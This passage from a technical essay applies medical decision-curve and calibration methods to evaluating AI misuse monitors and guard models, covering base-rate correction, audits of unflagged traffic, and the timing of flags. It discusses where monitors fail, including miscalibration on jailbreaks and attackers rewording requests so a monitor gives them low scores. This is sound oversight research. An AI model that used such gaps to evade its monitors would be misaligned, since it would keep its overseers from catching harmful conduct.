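The Brier score therefore gives every threshold from 0 to 100% equal weight. Log loss gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the exchange rate t/(1 − t), so thresholds from 0.1% to 1% get about as much weight as thresholds from 1% to 9%. Flores and colleagues point out that if one plots regret against the logarithm of the exchange rate, the area under the curve is the log loss.

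The results for the two monitors, and for a useless one that gives every conversation a probability of 0.1%, are:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Always 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00083 | 0.00098 | 0.00100 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.00525 | 0.00527 | 0.00791 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A is better by Brier score, the two nearly tie on log loss, and B is better by AUROC. By Brier score, B is hardly better than the useless monitor, even though it catches 95% of harmful conversations. About 98% of B's Brier score comes from thresholds above 1.9%, where its operator flags nothing. B is better than A only at thresholds below 0.9%, which make up less than a hundredth of the range.

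The near tie on log loss comes from the same kind of averaging. B's advantage at low thresholds and A's at high ones almost cancel out, but one monitor may be much better at the particular threshold an operator uses.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, object to this weighting. They imagine surgery for a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is relatively harmless, while overlooking the spread lets the cancer return, so surgeons should act on a low probability. Two tests have the same AUROC:

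| Test | TPR | FPR | AUROC | Brier score | Net benefit at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 50% | 5% | 0.725 | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.725 | 0.139 | 0.169 |

The specific test has the better Brier score but is much less useful. At this threshold, its net benefit is even lower than the 0.158 from removing the nodes from everyone. The Brier score can also favor the less useful of two miscalibrated models. In the same setting, a model that underestimated the risk had a better Brier score than one that overestimated it (0.154 versus 0.171), although the overestimating model had the higher net benefit at the 5% threshold. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) later made a similar argument against F1.

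Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as an overall measure of the quality of predictions, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models. But they object to using it to decide whether doctors should use a test, or which of two tests to use. They acknowledge that they did not examine versions of the score that weight the two kinds of error differently.

Flores and colleagues supply such a version. They start from the relation

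NB(t) = π − R(t) / (1 − t).

The two approaches therefore always agree at any single threshold. They disagree in the lymph node example because the sensitive test is better only at thresholds below 20%, and the Brier score also averages over thresholds from 20% to 100%. Between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test has lower average regret than the specific one (0.059 against 0.093).

A shortcut for this calculation is to compute two Brier scores, subtract the second from the first, and divide by 2(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. The first score uses the predicted probabilities, with those below a raised to a and those above b lowered to b. The second uses the true outcomes in place of the predictions, adjusted in the same way. (Flores and colleagues omit the 2 from the statement of their theorem but include it in their proof.) They call the result a bounded-threshold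 Brier score and derive a bounded log loss similarly.

They tried both on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst overall Brier score of the four they compared (0.0415 versus 0.0263 for the others). But between 1.66% and 3%, the range where doctors would use its probabilities, it had the lowest regret by either bounded score.

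Restricting the range also changes the result for the two monitors:

| Thresholds included | Weighting | Average regret of A | Average regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | Equal for each t | 0.00042 | 0.00049 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Equal for each t | 0.00050 | 0.00032 |
| 0.1% to 3% | Equal for each t | 0.00051 | 0.00071 |
| 0.1% to 3% | Equal for each factor of ten | 0.00050 | 0.00044 |

Flores and colleagues seem right that the range was the main problem. A bounded score requires no more judgement than a decision curve, since both need a plausible range. A single number is also convenient for choosing among dozens of versions of a probe. But the last two rows cover the same thresholds and lead to opposite conclusions. If the range spans more than a factor of ten, a paper should state how it weights the thresholds and also show the curve.

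### Adding up benefits across thresholds

Averaging net benefit itself over the range can be misleading, because net benefit is measured in catches, and a catch may not be worth the same at every threshold.

Suppose two products use the same monitor, and a catch is worth 500 false alarms in one and 20 in the other. A's net benefit is 498 catches per million in the first product and 450 in the second, an average of 474. B's is 850 and 0, an average of 425, so A looks better. Multiplying the results by 500 and 20 converts them to false alarms avoided. The averages are then about 129,000 for A and 212,500 for B, so B looks better. The average in catches is right if the products differ only in how much harm a false alarm does, and the average in false alarms is right if they differ only in how much a catch is worth.

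Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, find the same issue when they compare decision curves with cost curves, which come from computer science and plot expected harm instead of benefit. One kind of cost curve, the Brier curve, shows twice the regret at each t, so the area under it is the Brier score. A Brier curve and a decision curve always identify the same model as better at any one threshold, but they rest on different assumptions across thresholds. A decision curve keeps the value of a catch fixed while the harm of a false alarm grows with t. A Brier curve keeps the sum of that value and harm fixed, so a catch loses value as a false alarm becomes more harmful.

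Millard and colleagues conclude that each assumption holds only in specific circumstances. For example, older men may have both more complications from a prostate biopsy and fewer years of life to gain from it, but the two need not change at the same rate. When a misuse monitor's response changes from a second check to a ban, a false alarm becomes much more harmful. A catch may also become more valuable, because a ban can prevent later attacks, but neither kind of curve assumes that both increase.

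Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, let the evaluator choose how much a catch is worth at each threshold. Their measure amounts to multiplying the net benefit at each threshold by that value and adding up the results. The Brier score and log loss correspond to two particular choices of values. To show why the values matter, they imagine two equally large groups of patients with thresholds of 10% and 11%. If the diagnosis hardly matters to one group and is life-or-death for the other, a plain average of the two net benefits is misleading, even though the thresholds are close.

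Using data from the Framingham Heart Study, they compared a model that used only a few facts patients could quickly provide with one that used more predictors. The decision was how closely to manage patients whose risk was too low for statins, and after consulting a clinician, they gave more weight to thresholds just below 10%. The larger model's advantage was equivalent to managing 0.5 more patients per 100 correctly (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). They recommend the measure as a supplement to decision curves, because a single number can hide that different models are best for different decisions.

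Operators of monitors often have a few distinct actions, such as a second check, a block and a ban, rather than a continuous range. They can calculate net benefit separately for each action and don't need to combine the results unless one monitor has to serve all three.

### How medical papers misuse decision curves

Close to 2,000 medical papers a year now mention decision curve analysis in their abstracts. A common mistake is to plot thresholds that nobody would use. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a cancer model plotted up to 80%, although no reasonable person would demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model* reports that a model for patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, is useful at thresholds from about 6% to 90%. A 90% threshold implies that an unnecessary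 intervention does nine times as much harm as a necessary one does good, which is hard to believe of nutritional care.

Other researchers choose the range after seeing the curve. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* plots thresholds from 0 to 100% and defines the reasonable range as the part between the points where the model's curve crosses the two reference lines. This is circular, because any model that is useful at some thresholds will be useful throughout a range defined this way. Under the same rule, the range would be 0.05% to 33% for Monitor A and 0.005% to 1.9% for Monitor B, and both would pass.

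A related mistake is to use the curve to choose the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe papers that find a model superior at thresholds between 30% and 40% and therefore advise patients to accept treatment if their risk is above that level. The curve can only show whether the model helps people who have already chosen a given threshold.

Plotting a decision curve over a wide range of thresholds does no harm if the researchers fix the range for their conclusions beforehand. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95%, but the researchers had specified that they would interpret only 5% to 30%, the range they considered suitable for sending a sample to an expert or taking more tissue.

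Mistakes like these may not be typical. *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors in the Use* (Capogrosso, 2019) reports that 92% of the reviewed studies interpreted their decision curves correctly and 81% clearly named the decision at issue. The studies were weakest on overfitting, which makes a model look better on the data used to build it. Among those that corrected their other results for overfitting, 61% left unclear whether they had also corrected the decision curve. The same question arises for any safety classifier whose developers used the test set to choose a layer, a prompt or a training run.

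### Whether net benefit needs confidence intervals

Few published decision curves show statistical uncertainty. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) proposed that researchers pick a few key thresholds, resample their data at least 1,000 times, and report a 95% interval for the difference in net benefit between two options.

Vickers, who worked on that proposal, has since argued against relying on such intervals. In a 2023 paper whose title also begins *Decision curve analysis*, he and three colleagues compare the problem to choosing between two buses to the station. One has arrived in time for the train on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but a passenger who must take one should still take the first.

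They then show how requiring statistical significance would affect the use of a model for prostate biopsies. In a test on 600 men, a quarter of whom had high-grade cancer, using the model at a threshold of 10% was equivalent to sparing 9 in 100 men a biopsy without missing any additional cancers. The 95% interval for its advantage over biopsying everyone just included zero. Reliably excluding zero would take four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few. Doctors who waited for significance would meanwhile go on doing biopsies that the model could have prevented.

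Other statisticians think readers need the intervals. Kerr, Marsh and Janes argue that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. Vickers and his colleagues reply that nobody has explained how an interval should change a decision. They would use uncertainty to decide whether to do more research, for example by estimating the probability that the model is the best option. If substantial harm is clearly possible, they would still recommend the model with the highest expected net benefit, but also call for more data.

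Their argument about the decision itself is convincing, but their argument about sample sizes is weaker for safety monitors. Recruiting 250,000 patients is rarely possible, whereas a large operator may see that many benign conversations in a day. Small test sets of benign cases can make net benefit extremely uncertain. If Monitor A wrongly flags one of 1,000 benign conversations, its true false positive rate could be from about 0.003% to 0.56%. With a catch worth 20 false alarms and a base rate of 0.1%, its net benefit could be as low as 220 catches per million or as high as 500. Scoring more benign traffic would narrow that range with little effort, and an operator who sees the interval will know that this is worth doing.

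These intervals don't account for uncertainty about the base rate. Resampling a benchmark keeps the assumed share of harmful conversations fixed, so if the real share is ten times lower, a narrow interval around a decision curve can miss the true value by far more than its width.

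## Calibration-in-the-large and the stricter levels of calibration

The decision curves of Monitors A and B assume that a score of 33% means a 33% chance of harm in traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Developers seldom have enough labelled traffic of that kind to calibrate a monitor. They usually have a benchmark with a much higher share of harmful cases, and probabilities that are correct on the benchmark can be hundreds of times too high in real use.

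### Four levels

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration and check them on the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours.

**Mean calibration**, or calibration-in-the-large, means that the average predicted probability equals the observed base rate. One measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of positive cases divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. For ADNEX it is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), because 434 women had cancer but the probabilities added up to about 353. Another measure is the calibration intercept, the amount one has to add to the log-odds of every prediction, ln(p/(1 − p)), to make the average prediction match the base rate. Adding ADNEX's intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and turns a prediction of 10% into 20%.

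**Weak calibration** also requires the predictions to have the right spread. This is measured by the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) is about right.

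**Moderate calibration** means that 30% of the cases with a prediction of 30% are positive, and likewise for every other value. The usual check is a calibration plot of the observed share of positive cases against the predicted probability. ADNEX's curve is almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk for nearly all groups of women.

**Strong calibration** means the predicted probabilities are right for every combination of the characteristics the model uses. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice, but evaluators can draw separate calibration plots for important groups.

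Moderate calibration is enough to keep a decision curve from falling below its two reference lines, but the scores can still hide important differences in risk between groups. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 30% to equal numbers of English and non-English conversations, and 50% of the English ones are harmful but only 10% of the others. The score matches the overall share that is harmful, but an operator who blocks at a threshold of 20% would block both groups, when blocking only the English ones would do more good.

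### Expected calibration error

AI researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of these measures. They group predictions by confidence, take the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Safety papers often use the classifier's confidence in its verdict, so a predicted 5% chance of harm counts as 95% confidence that the case is safe.

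ECE does not show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, and it depends on how the predictions are grouped. It is also too high on average in small samples, because chance deviations in either direction add to it. Errors within a group can also cancel. Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts of "harmful" and 100 of "safe", all with 90% confidence. If 80 of the "harmful" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are right, 90% are right overall and the ECE is zero, although the monitor is overconfident when it says "harmful" and underconfident when it says "safe".

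The most serious problem with ECE for monitoring is that it is an average, so rare high scores hardly affect it. Suppose Monitor A's low score is correct but its high score is 99.8% when the correct value is 33.4%. Only 0.15% of conversations get the high score, so the ECE is about 0.1%, which looks excellent. But an operator who bans users when the chance of harm is at least 50% would act on all 1,499 high-scoring conversations per million, and 999 of those actions would be wrong. The net benefit would be −499 catches per million conversations.

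A monitor can have a low ECE and still detect little. For example, a monitor that gives every conversation a probability of 0.1% is useless, but its ECE is zero if that is the base rate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed the most harmful items (54%).

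Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool. They advise against significance tests because a badly calibrated model can pass on a small dataset and a nearly perfect one can fail on a large dataset. For a monitor of rare misuse, the plot also needs logarithmic axes.

### Why the average fails first

Suppose that the developers of Monitor A calibrate it on a benchmark in which half of the conversations are harmful. The high score then becomes 99.8%, because A gives it to 50% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of benign ones. The low score becomes 33.4%. Both are correct on the benchmark. An operator now uses them unchanged on real traffic, with a threshold of 4.8% because one catch is worth 20 false alarms:

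| | Benchmark | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 33.5% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.003 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −6.9 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Net benefit at t = 4.8%, in catches per million | 475,000 | −48,950 |

Both scores are above 4.8%, so the operator flags everything. This is the right policy on the benchmark, because half of the conversations there are harmful, but in real traffic it is far worse than having no monitor. Neither the slope nor AUROC detects the problem, because a change in the base rate doesn't affect them.

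Medical models tend to have a milder version of this problem, because researchers often develop them on patients similar to those they will later be used on. ADNEX's odds were too low by a factor of about 2.2, while those of the benchmark-calibrated Monitor A are too high by a factor of 999.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about the base rate in *Safety Reconstructed*. They trained LLaDA-Guard, a guard model (a language model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe), on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and they convert its score to a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common.

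### Correcting for the base rate

If only the base rate differs, the repair needs no new labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score s is positive are

P(positive | s) / P(negative | s) = π / (1 − π) × P(s | positive) / P(s | negative).

The last ratio, called the likelihood ratio, depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class. If those distributions stay the same, moving from an old base rate to a new one changes only the first factor:

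new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Moving from a base rate of 50% to 0.1% divides the odds by 999, which subtracts ln 999, or 6.9, from the log-odds. The odds for Monitor A's high score fall from 500:1 to 500:999, a probability of 33.4%. The probability for its low score falls from 33.4% to 0.05%. (The two 33.4% figures match by coincidence.) At a threshold of 4.8%, the operator now flags only the high scores, and the net benefit rises from −48,950 to 450 catches per million.

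The operator could also leave the scores alone and correct the threshold. Multiplying the threshold's odds of 1 to 20 by 999 gives a threshold of 98% on the benchmark scale, which produces the same flags as correcting the scores. The exchange rate in the net benefit formula stays at 1/20 because the harms haven't changed.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, offers hospitals this correction. Users can enter the local share of resistant infections, and its web application combines that share with each patient's likelihood ratio.

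*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction and notes that it doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds but can increase or decrease the error in the probability. In safety monitoring, the increase can be large. For example, scores of 99.8% and 99.6% on a balanced benchmark become 33% and 20% after correction for a base rate of 0.1%. A benchmark can therefore support precise probabilities in real use only if it has enough benign cases to distinguish such close scores.

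The new base rate is often a guess. If the operator corrects for 0.1% but only 0.01% of conversations are harmful, a high score from A means a predicted probability of 33.4%, when 4.8% of the conversations with that score are harmful. At a threshold of 4.8%, this error does no harm because flagging those conversations breaks even. At a threshold of 20%, the operator would flag them for a net benefit of −200 catches per million conversations.

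One can also estimate the base rate from unlabelled traffic. A common method starts with a guess, corrects the predictions for it, uses their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options the user supplies. They resampled five datasets to change how common each class was. Because nobody outside the company knows what base rate Jev's probabilities are based on, they used its average prediction on a development set instead. The method lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibration with labels lowered ECE far more. The researchers call these shifts moderate, so the results may not carry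 over to a drop in base rate from 50% to 0.1%.

When misuse is rare, the method is also sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. Monitor A gives a high score to 0.15% of conversations, and two thirds of those are false alarms. If its false positive rate in real traffic were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the estimated base rate would be 0.3%, three times the true rate.

### Shifts within each class

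Prior correction works only if scores for harmful conversations have the same distribution in real use as on the benchmark, and so do scores for benign conversations. Karne's thresholds drifted between two collections of benign prompts, so the condition on benign conversations can easily fail.

Suppose A's false positive rate triples to 0.3%. After prior correction, its high score is still 33.4%, but only 14.3% of the conversations that receive it are harmful. An operator with a threshold of 20% expects a net benefit of 250 catches per million conversations but gets −249.

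*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore treats a changed base rate as one possible cause of miscalibration and tests whether the data fit that explanation. If a model was calibrated before, an operator can correct for the observed base rate and redraw the calibration plot. If the curve still departs from the diagonal by more than chance would explain, something else has changed too.

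With labels from real use, an operator can fit the correction instead of deriving it:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

This is logistic recalibration, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling. Van Calster and colleagues used it to correct ADNEX. Several other methods fix one of the two numbers:

| Method | a | b | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | From the two base rates | 1 | A changed base rate |
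| Intercept-only recalibration | Fitted | 1 | A wrong average |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | Fitted | Predictions that are too extreme or too timid |
| Logistic recalibration | Fitted | Fitted | A wrong average and a wrong spread |

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses the intercept-only version, choosing the intercept *a* so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in a labelled pilot sample. This suits a small sample because only one number has to be estimated. But it would lower Monitor A's high score only from 33.4% to 21%, because the same shift also lowers the low score, which was already right. The operator with a threshold of 20% would still flag the high scores. Logistic recalibration could give both scores their correct values, 14.3% and 0.05%.

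Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for miscalibration in AI research, but it can't correct for a change in base rate. It leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged and never moves any other prediction across 50%, so it can't lower the benchmark-calibrated high score from 99.8% to the correct 33.4%.

None of these methods can restore lost discrimination. If attackers learn to word their requests so that A gives 90% of them a low score, recalibration will make the predicted risks accurate again, but A will still miss those requests.

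### Tuning the threshold instead

An operator can do just as well by skipping calibration and picking the threshold with the highest net benefit on recent traffic. Choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it and then using the threshold t, according to a theoretical result by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that Flores and colleagues cite. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed this result in experiments.

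Flagging the cases with a particular score is worthwhile exactly when at least a share t of them is positive. To find the best threshold, the operator has to learn whether that share is above or below t, which is part of what a calibration plot shows. This is why ADNEX did best with a threshold of 6% instead of 10%. Adding its intercept of 0.81 to the log-odds turns a prediction of about 5% into one of 10%.

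Bista and colleagues tried a plain threshold, temperature scaling, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, on Claude Sonnet 4's phishing scores. All three methods flagged exactly the same share of phishing emails and the same share of legitimate ones. Recalibration had no effect because they set each threshold to meet the same false-alarm limit, so the threshold moved with the scores.

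As the objection says, a single decision needs correct probabilities only around its threshold. Calibrated scores are more useful when there are several decisions, because an operator can send a conversation to a second check at 1% and ban the user at 50% without tuning each threshold separately. Tuning a threshold also requires labels, and even many labels can leave the decision unclear. If 48 of 1,000 labelled conversations with a given score are harmful, the true share could be from about 3.6% to 6.3%, so an operator with a threshold of 4.8% still wouldn't know whether to flag conversations with that score.

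### Harmful cases that nobody reads

Most monitoring labels come from people who review flagged cases. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, because doctors tend to verify a disease only in patients who test positive.

If reviewers read all 1,499 conversations that Monitor A flags out of a million, they find 500 harmful ones. The other 500 harmful conversations are among the 998,501 that nobody reads. An operator who treats unread conversations as benign would calculate a true positive rate of 100% instead of 50% and a base rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%. Recalibrating on these labels would set the low score to zero.

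Negative labels have a similar problem. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-legitimate emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, and none of these is a random sample. They suggest sampling so that the labelled emails resemble the traffic in features that affect the scores, such as whether an email has full headers.

Verification bias doesn't affect every quantity. Net benefit depends only on the numbers of true and false positives, so the operator can calculate it for the current threshold, or any higher one, from the flagged cases alone. If two monitors run on the same traffic, the operator can estimate the difference in their net benefit by reviewing a random sample of the conversations that only one of them flags. But the operator can't tell from flagged cases whether a lower threshold would be better, or how many attacks both monitors miss.

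To learn that, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged traffic. About one in 2,000 of A's unflagged conversations is harmful, so large samples are necessary:

| Unflagged conversations audited | Harmful ones found | Harmful ones missed per million (95% confidence) | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | Below about 1,000 | Above about 33% |
| 20,000 | 10 | About 240 to 920 | About 35% to 68% |
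| 200,000 | 100 | About 410 to 610 | About 45% to 55% |

An audit of 3,000 of Monitor A's unflagged conversations has about a 22% chance of finding no harmful ones, even though A misses half of all harmful conversations. Auditing a better monitor takes even more reading. Only about one in 19,000 of Monitor B's unflagged conversations is harmful, so an auditor would have to read about 190,000 on average to find ten.

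Targeted sampling can reduce this work. Suppose the operator uses B to divide A's unflagged conversations into those B flags and those it does not, audits 10,000 from each group, and weights the results by group size. If the two monitors make independent errors within each class, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 160 to below 70, against a true value of 500. A purely random audit would need about 100,000 readings to be as precise. The operator must still sample the conversations that neither monitor flags, or the audit would overlook any attack that gets past both.

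Reviewers' mistakes also matter at these base rates. If they wrongly label one in 1,000 benign conversations as harmful, an audit of 20,000 conversations produces about 20 false findings alongside 10 true ones. A second person should therefore check every conversation labeled harmful.

### Guard models on unfamiliar data

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Every model had an average ECE above 10%, and many predictions had a confidence of 90% to 100%. Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On these, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar.

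Temperature scaling seems to work much better when the labels used to fit the temperature come from the same dataset as the test items. Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9, and dividing the log-odds by 9 turns a confidence of 99.9% into 68%. Liu and colleagues instead fitted temperatures on one dataset and applied them to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the average ECE of MD-Judge, another guard, rose from 11.4% to 14.5% on answers. The two studies used different models, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

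Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. It measures a guard's bias on an input without content, such as a single space, and corrects for it. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

The calibration of newer guards still varies a lot between datasets. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets held out of LLaDA-Guard's training. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%, but its ECE ranged from 1.9% to 16% across datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC and an ECE of 13.8%. One dataset, PHTest, contained only harmless prompts, many with words that look dangerous. The smaller Granite Guardian model had an ECE of 65% on PHTest, which is worrying because most real traffic is also harmless.

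Most of these datasets have a much higher proportion of harmful cases than ordinary traffic, so even a guard with a low ECE on them needs a correction for the base rate. The correction is simple for LLaDA-Guard because its score estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator would subtract 6.9 from the score before converting it to a probability. Calibration would then depend on the distribution of scores within each class staying the same in ordinary traffic, and the differences between datasets give little reason to expect that.

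Sometimes nobody is allowed to read the traffic, which rules out audits as well. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) used labelled public data to train separate models that predict whether a guard's decision was correct. Each of 13 datasets was used in turn as the test set, after training on the other 12. The best-calibrated combination ranked decisions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.78, but its ECE was still 20.6%. The paper recommends using such scores to choose which decisions to send to a stronger checker, not to estimate how often the guard is right.

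## When the value of a flag differs between cases

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can lead to poor decisions if some flags are worth much more than others. The total value of a monitor is the sum, over all flagged cases, of

value of a flag = outcome if flagged − outcome if left alone.

Net benefit replaces this difference with b for every positive case and −h for every negative one. This assumes that every catch is worth the same, that every false alarm does the same harm, that the value of one flag doesn't depend on other flags, and that the action works.

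Random variation in the value of a flag causes little error in net benefit, because b and h can be averages. Net benefit is misleading when one monitor's catches are worth more on average than another's, or when the average value changes with the threshold or the number of flags.

### Requests the model would refuse anyway

Blocking a request adds little if the model would have refused it anyway. In a September 2026 study, Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and sampled eight responses to each from the model the monitors were meant to protect. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne then tested seven monitors, four reading text and three reading the model's activations, with each threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts.

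Every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model refused than of those it answered. In the part of the test where the model answered most often, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large for refused requests, and the monitors caught only 4% to 55% of answered ones. Most monitors still had an AUROC above 0.85, because AUROC gives every harmful request equal weight, whether or not the model would answer it. Allowing a false positive rate of 10% narrowed the gap for the text monitors but didn't close it.

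A gap like this can turn a monitor's net benefit from positive to negative. Suppose the model behind Monitor A would refuse 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, and A catches 54% of those 900 and 14% of the other 100. A still makes 500 catches, but only 14 of them prevent an answer. If a catch is worth 20 false alarms, counting only those 14 lowers A's net benefit from 450 catches per million conversations to −36.

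This correction is right for blocking, but it undervalues flags used to review accounts. Someone whose request the model refuses may try again, and a model that refused eight times might comply on the ninth attempt, so a flag that leads to a ban can prevent later harm.

Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a false alarm if the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have started to do harm. When prompted to judge the agent's actions, most of the models they used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of such conversations, far above the 10% false-alarm budget. Little is lost if a flag only ends a conversation that the agent has already declined to continue, but if a person has to read the conversation, they have less time to review other flags.

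### Flags that come too early or too late

A flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data comes too late to prevent the leak. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark therefore marks a harm window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful step until it completes the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

These are results for one of the benchmark's two kinds of misuse, with false positive rates of at most 10%:

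| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged at any time | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out relevant quotes, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

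The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, and credit for timing fell by about 12 percentage points on average when they set the thresholds on separate data. On the other kind of misuse, the last two monitors in the table did much better, with 95% and 90% of first flags inside the window.

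Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, which makes the result less alarming than it looks, because an early block still prevents the harm. But an early block may interrupt legitimate steps, and a reviewer may see too little evidence to confirm it. Of 21 early flags the researchers inspected, one came before anything harmful had appeared, and many others came at preparatory steps. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the credit by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models labelled it, and two of them chose exactly the same message in only about two thirds of the 40 conversations checked.

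Net benefit can account for timing if b depends on when the flag comes. For a system that blocks misuse, b could stay nearly constant until the harm is complete and then drop to zero. For an agent doing long and valuable work, an early flag should count for less, because interrupting the work does harm.

### Whether the action is worth its price

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of acting on an alarm. It studied simulated robot arms controlled by AI models, with monitors that predict when an attempt at a task will fail. The simulator can restore a saved moment, so the researchers could compare letting the robot continue with making it perform a recovery movement from the same state. They used the lengths of the attempts to calculate the loss from a third option, stopping the attempt and starting again.

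Their condition for stopping to be worthwhile is a limit on the false positive rate. In the notation used for net benefit, it is

break-even FPR = π/(1 − π) × TPR × b/h,

which is the rate at which net benefit equals zero. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. The base rate of failure was 13.7%, and the monitor caught 87.9% of failures. Stopping a failing attempt saved an average of 87 of its 220 steps, worth about 0.09 resets at the prices the researchers assumed. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again and might fail the next time. The break-even false positive rate was therefore 1.01%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

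These values imply that a false alarm does about 14 times as much harm as a catch does good, so an alarm is worth acting on only if the chance of failure is at least 93%. By the same figures, about 66% of this monitor's alarms were correct. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have done more harm than good with a false positive rate above about 3%.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five commonly used measures of detection and timing gave favourable results in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the combinations reliably lowered costs compared with never intervening. The comparisons overlap, so they are not 75 separate pieces of evidence. The detection measures also partly reflected elapsed time. Every failure ran until the 220-step limit, so counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1. Using only an early part of each attempt reduced the AUROC of the monitor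 that watched for lack of movement from 0.979 to 0.637.

The same fact limits how far the negative result applies. If every failure is a timeout, a correct alarm saves only time. An alarm that stops a robot from breaking something would be worth more, but the simulations included no such damage. One monitor lowered costs in three of six tests on weaker robots, which failed more often. Making the robot try a recovery movement instead of starting again also reduced the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the stronger robots the cost was still not reliably lower than that of doing nothing.

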